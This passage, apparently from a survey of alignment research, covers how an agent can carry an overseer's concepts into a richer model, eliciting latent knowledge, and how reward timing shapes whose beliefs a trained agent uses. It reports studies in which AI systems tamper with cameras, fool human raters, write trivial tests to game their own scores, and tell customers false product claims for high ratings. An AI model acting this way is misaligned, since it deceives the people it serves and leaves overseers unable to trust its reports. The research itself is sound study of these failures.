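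De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search was nearly this:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value if the old cells were worth 0, 2, 6 and 10 |
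|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |

The agent's original goal carries over to the fifth cell, as hoped. The last column shows the map applied to a finer set of values, where the extra cell gets a value halfway between those of its neighbors.

The map is less reliable for predictions. An agent in the second of the five cells that moves right will be in the third. If the agent instead maps its state into the old model, makes the prediction there, and maps the result back, it gives the fourth cell a probability of 0.715 and the third only 0.283. So the agent should use the map to carry over values and its new model to predict the effects of its actions, as it would under the agent-belief rule.

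De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and the search is too slow for large models. When the old model is an overseer's, the method can also mix up states that the overseer might value very differently, such as a stranger's real smile and a pained grin that looks just like it. The search compares states only by how they behave, so swapping two states that lead to exactly the same behavior and sensor readings doesn't affect the total.

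### Keeping a loose human model fixed

Kosoy's agent has the overseer's prior but can observe and compute more than the overseer. Its values must apply under every hypothesis it might come to believe. Kosoy therefore requires a translation of the overseer's values into the terms of each hypothesis in advance, instead of searching for one after the agent's beliefs change.

The method starts with a rough model of the world, expressed in the overseer's concepts, and a reward, $r$, for each state of that model. The rough model gives only ranges for many probabilities. Each hypothesis the agent can consider is a more detailed model with an interpretation map, $\iota$, which assigns each detailed state to a state of the rough model. The detailed model's probabilities must stay within the rough model's ranges. A detailed state $s$ has reward $r(\iota(s))$.

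Suppose that in the rough model, a sound bridge has a probability of at least 0.9 of holding under a truck, and an unsound one has a probability of at most 0.5. One engineering hypothesis might distinguish light, moderate and heavy rust, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.3. Its interpretation map would classify bridges with light or moderate rust as sound and those with heavy rust as unsound. The overseer's values would then still apply as the agent learned more about rust.

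But suppose that bridges with moderate rust actually hold with a probability of 0.7. That is too low for a sound bridge and too high for an unsound one, so a hypothesis that includes this probability has no interpretation map, and the agent can't consider it, however accurate its predictions are. The designer could loosen the ranges to "at least 0.6" for sound bridges and "at most 0.8" for unsound ones. The agent could then consider the hypothesis, but a bridge at 0.7 could count as either sound or unsound. This would produce two hypotheses with the same predictions but different values, and the agent couldn't use any observation to tell which was right.

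A designer using this method therefore has to choose how loose to make the overseer's concepts. If they are too strict, the agent can't believe some true things, and if they are too loose, it doesn't know what the overseer values. Kosoy acknowledges that the approach leaves many questions open.

### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one reasoner can be sure that its latent variable is translatable, without knowing which variables the other reasoner uses. They assume that both reasoners make the same predictions about two parts of the observable world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each reasoner's latent variable fully explains how the two parts are connected. For an overseer and an agent, the question is when the agent's variable, whatever it is, will always be enough to work out the overseer's variable, $\Lambda$.

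The answer is that $\Lambda$ has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. For anyone who knows $\Lambda$, seeing one part reveals nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each part is enough to work out $\Lambda$ without the other.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is very nearly one. It can be determined by measuring any small region, and once it is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

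The conditions are sufficient because the agent's variable explains the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must contain any information that appears in both. By redundancy, this includes the overseer's variable $\Lambda$. Redundancy is also necessary. The agent could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, since anyone who knows $X_1$ has nothing more to learn about it from $X_2$. $\Lambda$ is then translatable only if $X_1$ determines it. The agent could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine $\Lambda$ too.

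The theorem also holds approximately, with the missing information measured in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals which result was more common in the first, and the missing information averages 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the more common result in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

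The same calculation shows how reliably symptoms must identify depression for the theorem to be useful. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are depressed, $X_1$ is their sleep and appetite, and $X_2$ is their mood and energy. If each pair of symptoms identifies depression correctly 99% of the time, either pair leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient is depressed. If depression also fully explains how the pairs are connected, any agent that makes the same predictions and has a variable that explains the connection can use that variable to determine whether a patient is depressed, with at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty. But if each pair is right only 80% of the time, the bound rises to 1.44 bits, which guarantees nothing because uncertainty about a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1 bit.

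Some variables have no natural latent behind them, even approximately. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the overseer and the agent still have to find it. The assumption of equal predictions fits awkwardly with consulting the agent because it predicts better, but Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about $X_1$ and $X_2$. An overseer and an agent could agree about everyday observations of rivers and trucks, use those observations to match their concepts, and still disagree about whether an old bridge will hold.

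### Concepts as well-organized notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this idea from single variables to whole systems of concepts. Demski's *Condensation* illustrates the theory with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to organize the notebooks so that clerks fetch as few pages as possible.

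For example, a question about the bridge might take ten pages to answer and one about the ferry another ten, with the same four pages about the river in both:

| Way of organizing the notebooks | Pages for the bridge question | Pages for the ferry question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One notebook per question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A river notebook and one for each crossing | 10 | 10 | 16 |

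The last system is at least as good as the others for every set of questions. Its river notebook holds exactly what the two answers share and serves as a concept in the theory. Eisenstat proved that if two people organize the same information almost as well as is theoretically possible, their concepts approximately correspond. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarizes this as the claim that the question "what are the concepts in this data" has a right answer.

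Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists several limitations. Some information can't be organized this well, even approximately. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching pages but not of thinking about them. He also finds it hard to justify the assumptions about visitors and tags, except by the results they lead to. The agent also may not organize its knowledge around the overseer's questions. For example, an agent trained to predict bridge failures has no reason to keep a notebook on whether a bridge is beautiful.

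Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) looks at how closely two systems of concepts must match. Under strict conditions, each concept in one system has a single counterpart in the other. These conditions hold, for example, when people roll a collection of biased dice many times and the concepts are the biases. The match is looser for a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by one at each step. Two people might summarize the same walk by noting its position at different times. Their notes don't correspond one to one, but each person can estimate any position in their own notes from a few in the other's.

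The looser match may be enough to apply $U_H$. The agent doesn't need its own variable for soundness if it can compute soundness from a few variables it does have. Eisenstat acknowledges that the dice example is artificial and that the theory needs more realistic ones.

### Whether real systems learn human concepts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds often converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words refer to. Researchers have also found many human-like concepts inside neural networks.

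Other results are less encouraging. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) considers a user who hopes that a model has one latent variable for color and another for size. The paper warns that the same generative model can learn completely different concepts, so generating realistic data isn't enough to show that a model has learned the user's concepts.

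In another test, researchers looked for high-level variables in a small neural network trained on a divisibility task, without an expert proposing the variables first. According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), the variables they found had an average correlation of 0.80 with one expected concept. On a different measure of agreement, two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, while negative controls scored at most 0.14. The lower scores are hard to interpret because the network may have solved the problem another way, such as with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. The researchers also hadn't yet tested whether changing these variables would reliably change what a network does on complex tasks.

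These tests concern concepts far simpler than most human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely covers friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a standard list of test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One commenter doubted that even "chair" would pass, since what chairs have in common is that one person can sit on them. Another suggested adding honesty. People who set out poisoned bait for ants are deceiving them, but few would call this dishonest, because people don't think of ants as partners in communication. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might think of humans in the same way. Its concept of honesty could then match ours very closely and still not apply to how it treats us.

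### Letting the overseer's beliefs decide what counts as tracking

Demski thinks translation is close to the right idea. But if no good translation exists, he would like the agent to fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He also sees no strong reason for the overseer to want a translation. In *The Pointers Problem*, he asks what someone who wants to end depression could reasonably demand of an agent whose model they can't understand. He answers that, by the person's own beliefs, the agent's estimates of depression should track the truth.

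For instance, an overseer might believe that 95% of the patients the agent rates as recovered really have recovered, compared with 80% of those the overseer would rate that way. The overseer then has good reason to prefer the agent's ratings, even without knowing how the agent produces them. "Recovered" remains the overseer's concept. The agent only has to produce a rating, and $P_H$ determines how much that rating is worth. This extends the trusted-belief rule to an agent with different concepts, although the main results on total trust assume that both parties assign probabilities to the same states.

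The agent's ratings should be judged by how well they match the truth, because an agent rewarded for matching the overseer's own ratings could do well by fooling the overseer. The match also has to be robust. For example, patients' answers to a questionnaire might be a good guide to depression until an agent starts coaching patients on what to answer. Demski suggests that people can form beliefs about how close and how robust the match is by watching what the agent does and examining its design, even if they can't examine everything it has learned.

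Demski adds that, because hidden variables may not objectively exist, people have to decide what would count as a more accurate model of them. This is convincing for depression, because if depression is a set of connected symptoms, there may be no further fact about whether someone with three of the five is depressed. It is less convincing for soundness, since a bridge's collapse can show that the overseer was wrong to call it sound. Even so, the overseer decides that "sound" refers to whether a bridge will collapse rather than whether it rattles.

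The proposal inherits the trusted-belief rule's main weakness, which is that an overseer with poor judgment may trust the wrong measure. But it also lets the overseer drop a concept. An overseer might stop asking whether the agent tracks depression and approve a policy they expect to help patients, in which case they are back to using the overseer-belief rule.

### Reporting what the agent knows

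An overseer who trusts an agent's knowledge still needs a way to access it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searching for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the picture, but people who see only the predicted picture won't know about it.

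A natural remedy is to train a reporter, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the truck still by the river?" People can train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the model represents about the truck into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both as maps from the model's variables to the human's. Both get the footage right, but the simulator fills in everything else by reasoning as a person would. If thieves take the truck and play old footage to the camera, the translator will report that the truck is gone, while the simulator will report that it is still there.

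The translator gives the agent's beliefs about the overseer's latent variables, while the simulator gives the beliefs the overseer would form from the footage. An overseer who wants to use $P_A$ might therefore get a version of $P_H$ without realizing it.

Training can even favor the simulator. If 200 of 10,000 training answers are wrong because the footage fooled the person who gave them, the simulator will match all 10,000 and the translator only 9,800. Removing the wrong answers would only tie the two at 9,800.

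One idea for breaking the tie is to reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, since a simulator can ignore everything except the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary as required but would reveal nothing the person didn't already know. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

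The problem was still open in 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat the obstacle as one of principle. This is plausible because if two reporters give the same answer in every case that people can check, checking cannot reveal which is which, so a designer needs some further assumption about how networks learn. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic still counted eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

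A more hopeful proposal, from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a language model under many levels of oversight and tell it which level applies. When developers deploy the model, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal. The proposal draws on evidence that models can often judge whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find patterns related to truth in a network's internal activity without labeling any answers. This is good evidence that models have knowledge to elicit. But no one can supply training examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might tell the truth or say what the best-informed evaluator in its training would have said.

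### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider what the evaluator believed when giving feedback, rather than what the agent knows. They describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but people approved because it appeared to be grasping it. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could have credited their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

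Lang and Forré assume that people judge events by a limited number of features. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how far feature $\omega$ is really present in a course of events $\xi$, let $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ be how far the evaluator believes it is present after seeing observation $o$, and let $R_\omega$ be how much they value it. The true value and the feedback are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega.$$

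Both use the same $R$, so a designer who knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can try to work back from the feedback to the values.

Suppose an evaluator values delivering a load at 10 and damaging the truck at −20. A photo from the front makes them believe that the truck delivered its load undamaged, so they give a 10. But the truck has a dent on its side, so the true value is 10 − 20 = −10. If the evaluator sees only front photos, their feedback never depends on how much they mind damage, so any value for damage would fit the feedback. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it consists of exactly the differences in the value of real events that can arise without changing any feedback.

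After seeing a second photo, taken from an angle, the evaluator half believes that there is damage and gives a score of 0. The designer can now work out that damage is worth (0 − 10)/0.5 = −20, although the evaluator never saw the dent clearly. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator would believe in after some observation. Here, "delivered and damaged" is twice the belief from the angled photo minus the belief from the front one. If the designer knows nothing in advance about the evaluator's values, this condition is also necessary.

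The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be true, but the designer has to know what they are. A designer who assumed the angled photo had fully convinced the evaluator of the damage would value damage at only −10 and rate a damaged delivery at 0 instead of −10.

Since nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré also consider approximate descriptions that use different features. They prove that such a description can replace the true one if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. It can represent all these combinations if and only if some linear translation from its features to the evaluator's fits the evaluator's beliefs about each observation. They suggest looking for suitable features inside large AI models, where researchers have already used linear methods to find features that people can interpret. They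 have not tested this preliminary proposal in experiments.

### When nothing in the agent's model matches

The methods behave very differently when no translation exists:

| Approach | What happens without a translation |
|---|---|
| De Blanc's map | The search returns the map with the smallest mismatch, however large |
| Kosoy's interpretation maps | The agent never considers the hypothesis, however well it predicts |
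| Natural latents and condensation | The theorems guarantee nothing |
| Demski's tracking test | The overseer doesn't rely on the agent's estimates of that variable |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A direct translator has nothing to report |
| Lang and Forré's belief models | The values inferred from feedback may be wrong |

De Blanc's method is the most dangerous of these because the agent would keep acting as if nothing were wrong. Suppose the corridor turned out to be a loop with no ends, and the agent's sensors sometimes erred. The loop's five cells are all alike, so the search would either value them equally or arbitrarily value one the most. A designer could reduce the danger by having the agent stop and ask whenever the mismatch is large.

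Christiano doesn't expect to handle every case. In a talk on *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he argued that a method would provide much of what people need to deploy powerful AI safely even if it worked only in easy cases, where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to put that in human terms. Easy cases include a stolen truck but exclude changes in the agent's model that have no human description.

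Wentworth's ghosts seem harmless because if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy. Demski makes the case harder by imagining someone who tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors in everything they do, and who explains honesty, hard work and not killing relatives as ways to please them. If this person already has settled beliefs about how to live in a world without ghosts, an agent can learn those beliefs and act on them. The problem is difficult when the person wouldn't know what to do in such a world and wouldn't trust their own first reaction.

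Such a person might keep all their rules and drop the explanation. They might keep only what they never justified through ghosts, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which of their values the belief in ghosts had distorted. No translation between the two models can determine which of these is right, because the person's values don't yet settle it. Demski concludes that the person needs philosophical help deciding how to change their mind. An agent could offer that help, but it could also steer them toward values that are easier to satisfy.

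## How the timing of the score decides whose beliefs are used

Developers often train an agent without telling it whose beliefs to use. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a score (or reward) for each, and comes to favor the actions that score well. The decision about when to give the score can settle the choice between $P_H$ and $P_A$, even if nobody has thought about that choice.

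### Scoring the plan or the result

Suppose the overseer scores each plan before the truck leaves. They don't yet know whether the bridge will hold, so an honest score for plan $a$ is the expectation $\mathbb{E}_H[U_H \mid a]$, which is 7 for the bridge and 4 for the ferry. An agent that maximizes its score picks the plan with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\,\mathbb{E}_H[U_H \mid a]\,\big].$$

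The agent's beliefs matter here only for predicting what the overseer will say. If it knows the overseer's figures, it takes the bridge, even though it thinks the bridge has only a 0.2 chance of holding. If it is unsure, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the overseer's probability is 0.9 and a 20% chance that it is 0.5, it expects a score of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−5) = 4.6 and still takes the bridge.

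Now suppose the overseer waits and scores what happened: 10 for a quick crossing, −20 for a lost truck, 4 for the ferry. The score is then $U_H$ itself, and the agent must predict the result using $P_A$. It expects −14 from the bridge and 4 from the ferry, so it takes the ferry. The agent now follows the agent-belief rule, although the developer only decided to score results.

An agent that learns by trial and error can do this without explicit probabilities. If only one bridge in five holds, crossings score badly on average when the overseer grades results, and training pushes the agent toward ferries. If the overseer grades plans, crossings keep scoring 7 until the overseer notices the collapses and revises $P_H$.

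A single score can also depend on both the agent's and the overseer's beliefs. The overseer might see whether the truck arrived but have to guess how much the crossing shortened the bridge's life, which may not become clear for decades. The agent would then use $P_A$ to predict whether the truck arrives, but for the wear on the bridge it would only predict the overseer's guess.

### Scores based on partial evidence

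Between these extremes, the overseer sees some evidence of the result before giving a score. Suppose they receive a report on whether the truck arrived or was lost, and the report is right 90% of the time in either case. The overseer's probability that the bridge held rises from 0.9 to 0.99 after "arrived" and falls to 0.5 after "lost". The agent thinks "lost" is 74% likely, so it expects the overseer's probability to average 0.63 and the bridge's score to average −1.2.

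| How often the report is right | Overseer's later probability, as the agent expects it | Score the agent expects for the bridge | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.90 | 7.0 | Bridge |
| 70% | 0.86 | 5.7 | Bridge |
| 80% | 0.78 | 3.5 | Ferry |
| 90% | 0.63 | −1.2 | Ferry |
| 100% | 0.20 | −14.0 | Ferry |

The agent switches to the ferry when the report's accuracy reaches about 78%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of the pattern in the second column. When two people have different priors about a yes-or-no question, each expects better evidence to bring the other's estimate closer, on average, to their own prior. With more than two possible answers, the result requires further conditions on the priors and the evidence.

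Under $P_H$, however, the overseer expects the bridge to score 7 on average whether they grade it before the crossing, after a report or after seeing the truck, because nobody can expect evidence to shift their own estimate in a particular direction. An overseer who doesn't know that the agent disagrees therefore has no reason to think that the timing matters.

### Newcomb's problem with the payoff seen or hidden

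Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, found a similar effect for decision theories. He studied agents that choose whatever action they expect an overseer to score highest, as in Christiano's proposal. His causal model has five parts:

- $A$ is the agent's action.
- $H$ is the history of the environment. One part of it influences the agent, and the agent influences another part.
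- $O$ is what the overseer observes of $H$.
- $E_r$ is information about how to work out the score that only the overseer has.
- $R$ is the score, which the overseer calculates from $A$, $O$ and $E_r$.

The score estimates a utility function, $U(H)$. An overseer who reasons evidentially gives the ordinary conditional expectation, $\mathbb{E}[U(H) \mid e_r, a, o]$. One who reasons causally replaces $a$ with $do(a)$, which treats the action as if someone had set it from outside, so it provides no evidence about its own causes. The agent can also predict its score either way, so the overseer and the agent may use different decision theories.

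An overseer who is a causal decision theorist agrees that, once the agent has acted, the ordinary conditional expectation is the best estimate of how well things went. But if she gives that as the score, she may train the agent to choose in a way she considers irrational. To prevent this, she has to give scores that she thinks are inaccurate.

Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In the first, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent got. The score then depends only on the money, so the agent's own reasoning determines the choice. An evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one, while a causal agent takes both.

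In the second version, someone secretly invests the money in things the overseer values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice does cause the score. A causal overseer gives the higher score to taking both, so an evidential agent takes both. The agent's and the overseer's theories matter separately only when they differ:

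| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | Causal | Evidential | Both boxes |
| The payoff | Evidential | Causal | One box |
| Only the choice | Causal | Evidential | One box |
| Only the choice | Evidential | Causal | Both boxes |

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer must have the overseer give the score before observing anything new about the world. He acknowledges that this makes scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, designers must make sure that the overseer and the agent use the right decision theory.

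### Where the proof needs shared beliefs

It is tempting to read Oesterheld's result as a theorem about $P_H$ and $P_A$, but he uses one probability distribution for both parties. His simplest case, with an evidential agent and an evidential overseer, shows where this matters:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(H) \mid E_r, O, a] \,\big|\, a\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(H) \mid a].$$

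The second step uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of one's future estimates equals one's present estimate. If the two parties have different priors, the inner expectation uses $P_H$ and the outer one uses $P_A$, so the law no longer applies. With the 90% report, the agent expects a score of −1.2 for the bridge, which is neither party's expected utility.

The two extreme cases still hold when the priors differ. If the overseer sees the result, the inner expectation equals $U_H$, so the beliefs used are $P_A$. If the overseer learns only the action, the inner expectation is a fixed number for each action, and an agent that knows those numbers has nothing else to predict. But Oesterheld's conditions are looser than these two cases, and they aren't sufficient with different priors.

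His first version requires only that the observation tell the overseer enough that also knowing the action wouldn't change their estimate. The overseer doesn't have to see the result. Suppose the overseer scores a delivery by a one-line message, "delivered" or "lost", and ignores the route. They think "delivered" is true 99% of the time, and the agent thinks it is true 60% of the time. Once the message arrives, knowing the route wouldn't change the overseer's estimate, so the requirement is met. Yet the agent is predicting how the overseer will read the message, not whether the goods will arrive.

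In his second version, the overseer's private information causes a problem. Suppose again that a quick crossing is worth 20 if a buyer is still waiting and 0 if not, and that the overseer will find out which before scoring the plan. The overseer will then score the bridge at 16 if the buyer is waiting and −2 if not. If the ferry is still worth 4, an agent that knows the buyer has gone home expects the bridge to score −2 and takes the ferry. The agent has used $P_A$ for the buyer and $P_H$ for the bridge, even though the overseer scores the plan before anything happens.

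Oesterheld also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. This assumption excludes the agents for which the choice between $P_H$ and $P_A$ matters most, and dropping it causes problems even with a common prior. Suppose both parties start at 0.9, and then only the agent sees the strain sensor's warning. An overseer who scores the bare action still rates the bridge higher, so the agent takes the bridge, even though both would have preferred the ferry if the overseer had also seen the warning.

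One fix is for the agent to pass on the warning before the overseer gives the score, which works if the overseer can understand the warning. Another is for the overseer to score whole policies, because even under their own prior, heeding the sensor is better than always crossing. Oesterheld's model allows this second fix, because its "action" can be the choice of a policy.

### What a trained agent does when it sees its payoffs

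If the overseer grades results, the agent's decision theory matters, but developers seldom choose one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what common learning methods would do. Their agents keep a running estimate of each action's reward and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and a second box holds 5. The agent takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor knows how often the agent takes only the opaque box, and fills it equally often. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time earns an average of 9.9 when it does so and 14.9 when it takes both. It therefore starts taking both more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps trying both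 options and settles on a policy, it settles on taking both. It then earns 5 each time, although always taking one box would earn 10.

When an overseer grades results, what the agent learns depends on what the predictor tracks. If the predictor predicted each individual choice with 90% accuracy, taking one box would earn more on average, and the agent would learn to do so. The overseer may therefore get a one-boxer or a two-boxer regardless of their own view of Newcomb's problem. If they scored only the choice, and always scored one box higher, the agent would learn to take one box whatever the predictor tracked.

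### Rewarding steps by the overseer's foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning also lets results influence how an agent learns to take earlier steps. A step can earn a low score and still become more common if it tends to lead to high scores later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, removed that influence. In their method, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

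$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count. All foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer, who must give the estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved programming problems by first writing ten tests and then writing a program meant to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code.

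The researchers did ten training runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA on 649 problems, and kept another 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same scores. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the program's score also affected how the model learned to write tests. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

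After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs. By about 500 steps, the ordinary version had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call shortens the program by eight characters, which raises the score by 0.016 points. The ordinary version ended up with higher training scores than the MONA version, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

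This is good evidence that grading an agent by its results can go wrong when the agent helps to produce the grade. It is weaker evidence against the agent-belief rule, because that rule assumes that the score is $U_H$. Here the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, and the ordinary version was right about how to raise it. The scoring also required only modest foresight, since the scorer only checked whether each test was correct.

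Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce the foresight score, roughly from safest to least safe. They differ in whose forecast the score contains:

| How the overseer arrives at the score | Whose forecast it contains |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task and asks whether the step would help | The overseer's |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer's |
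| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The market's or the team's |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The simulator's |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The simulator's |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | Nobody's, since the score is the result |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. The third amounts to the trusted-belief rule if the overseer has reason to trust the market or the team. The last is ordinary reinforcement learning.

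They also prove that if the foresight score equals the true average of what an expert would achieve after the step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. The theorem therefore requires accurate forecasts. An overseer who expects crossing a bridge to yield 7, when the true average is −14, trains the agent to cross it.

MONA also makes some good surprises unlikely. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would hardly ever produce such a move, because no overseer would have scored it highly in advance. For this reason, and because people can still catch most reward hacking, they don't recommend MONA for current systems.

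*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested imperfect foresight in one of the original study's toy worlds, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With ordinary training, the original agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With a perfect foresight score, it did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never cheated. Heath replaced the perfect score with the predictions of two trained classifiers, one for intended behavior and one for cheating. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

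Heath attributes the failures to too little training. This is plausible, since this agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original for about a million. But an agent that usually fails at the task may also be too weak to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned forecast would stay safe once the agent became competent.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson about timing in *RLHS*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, before acting on the advice. The rating therefore depends on what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations.

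The researchers define two ways of valuing a conversation. If $EU(s)$ is the person's expected utility from state $s$ of the world, then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_H}[EU(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[EU(s)].$$

Here $b_H$ is the person's belief about the state of the world after the conversation, and $P_W$ is the belief given by the AI's world model. The second value replaces the person's beliefs with the AI's but keeps the person's utilities. The definitions assume that the person and the AI agree on how one state leads to another. They could disagree about whether a bridge is sound, for example, but not about how often sound bridges hold.

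In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature had a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product had a utility of the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In training, a language model played the customer and gave the ratings, either right after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

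The simulation came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model than the chatbot, which also played the customer. In a further test, the chatbot's own model did the simulating. The results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| When the rater scored the chatbot | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
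| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot earned almost perfect ratings while leaving customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. For instance, when a customer needed an 8K screen, a chatbot trained this way said two of the products had one, though none did. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes told the truth.

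Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
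| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the chatbots by immediate ratings would have concluded that they were equally good. The study is strong evidence against basing scores on beliefs that people form from the agent's own sales talk. But the outcomes were simple facts that buyers could check, such as a screen's resolution. The study doesn't test what happens when the overseer and the agent have different forecasts and neither can look up the answer.

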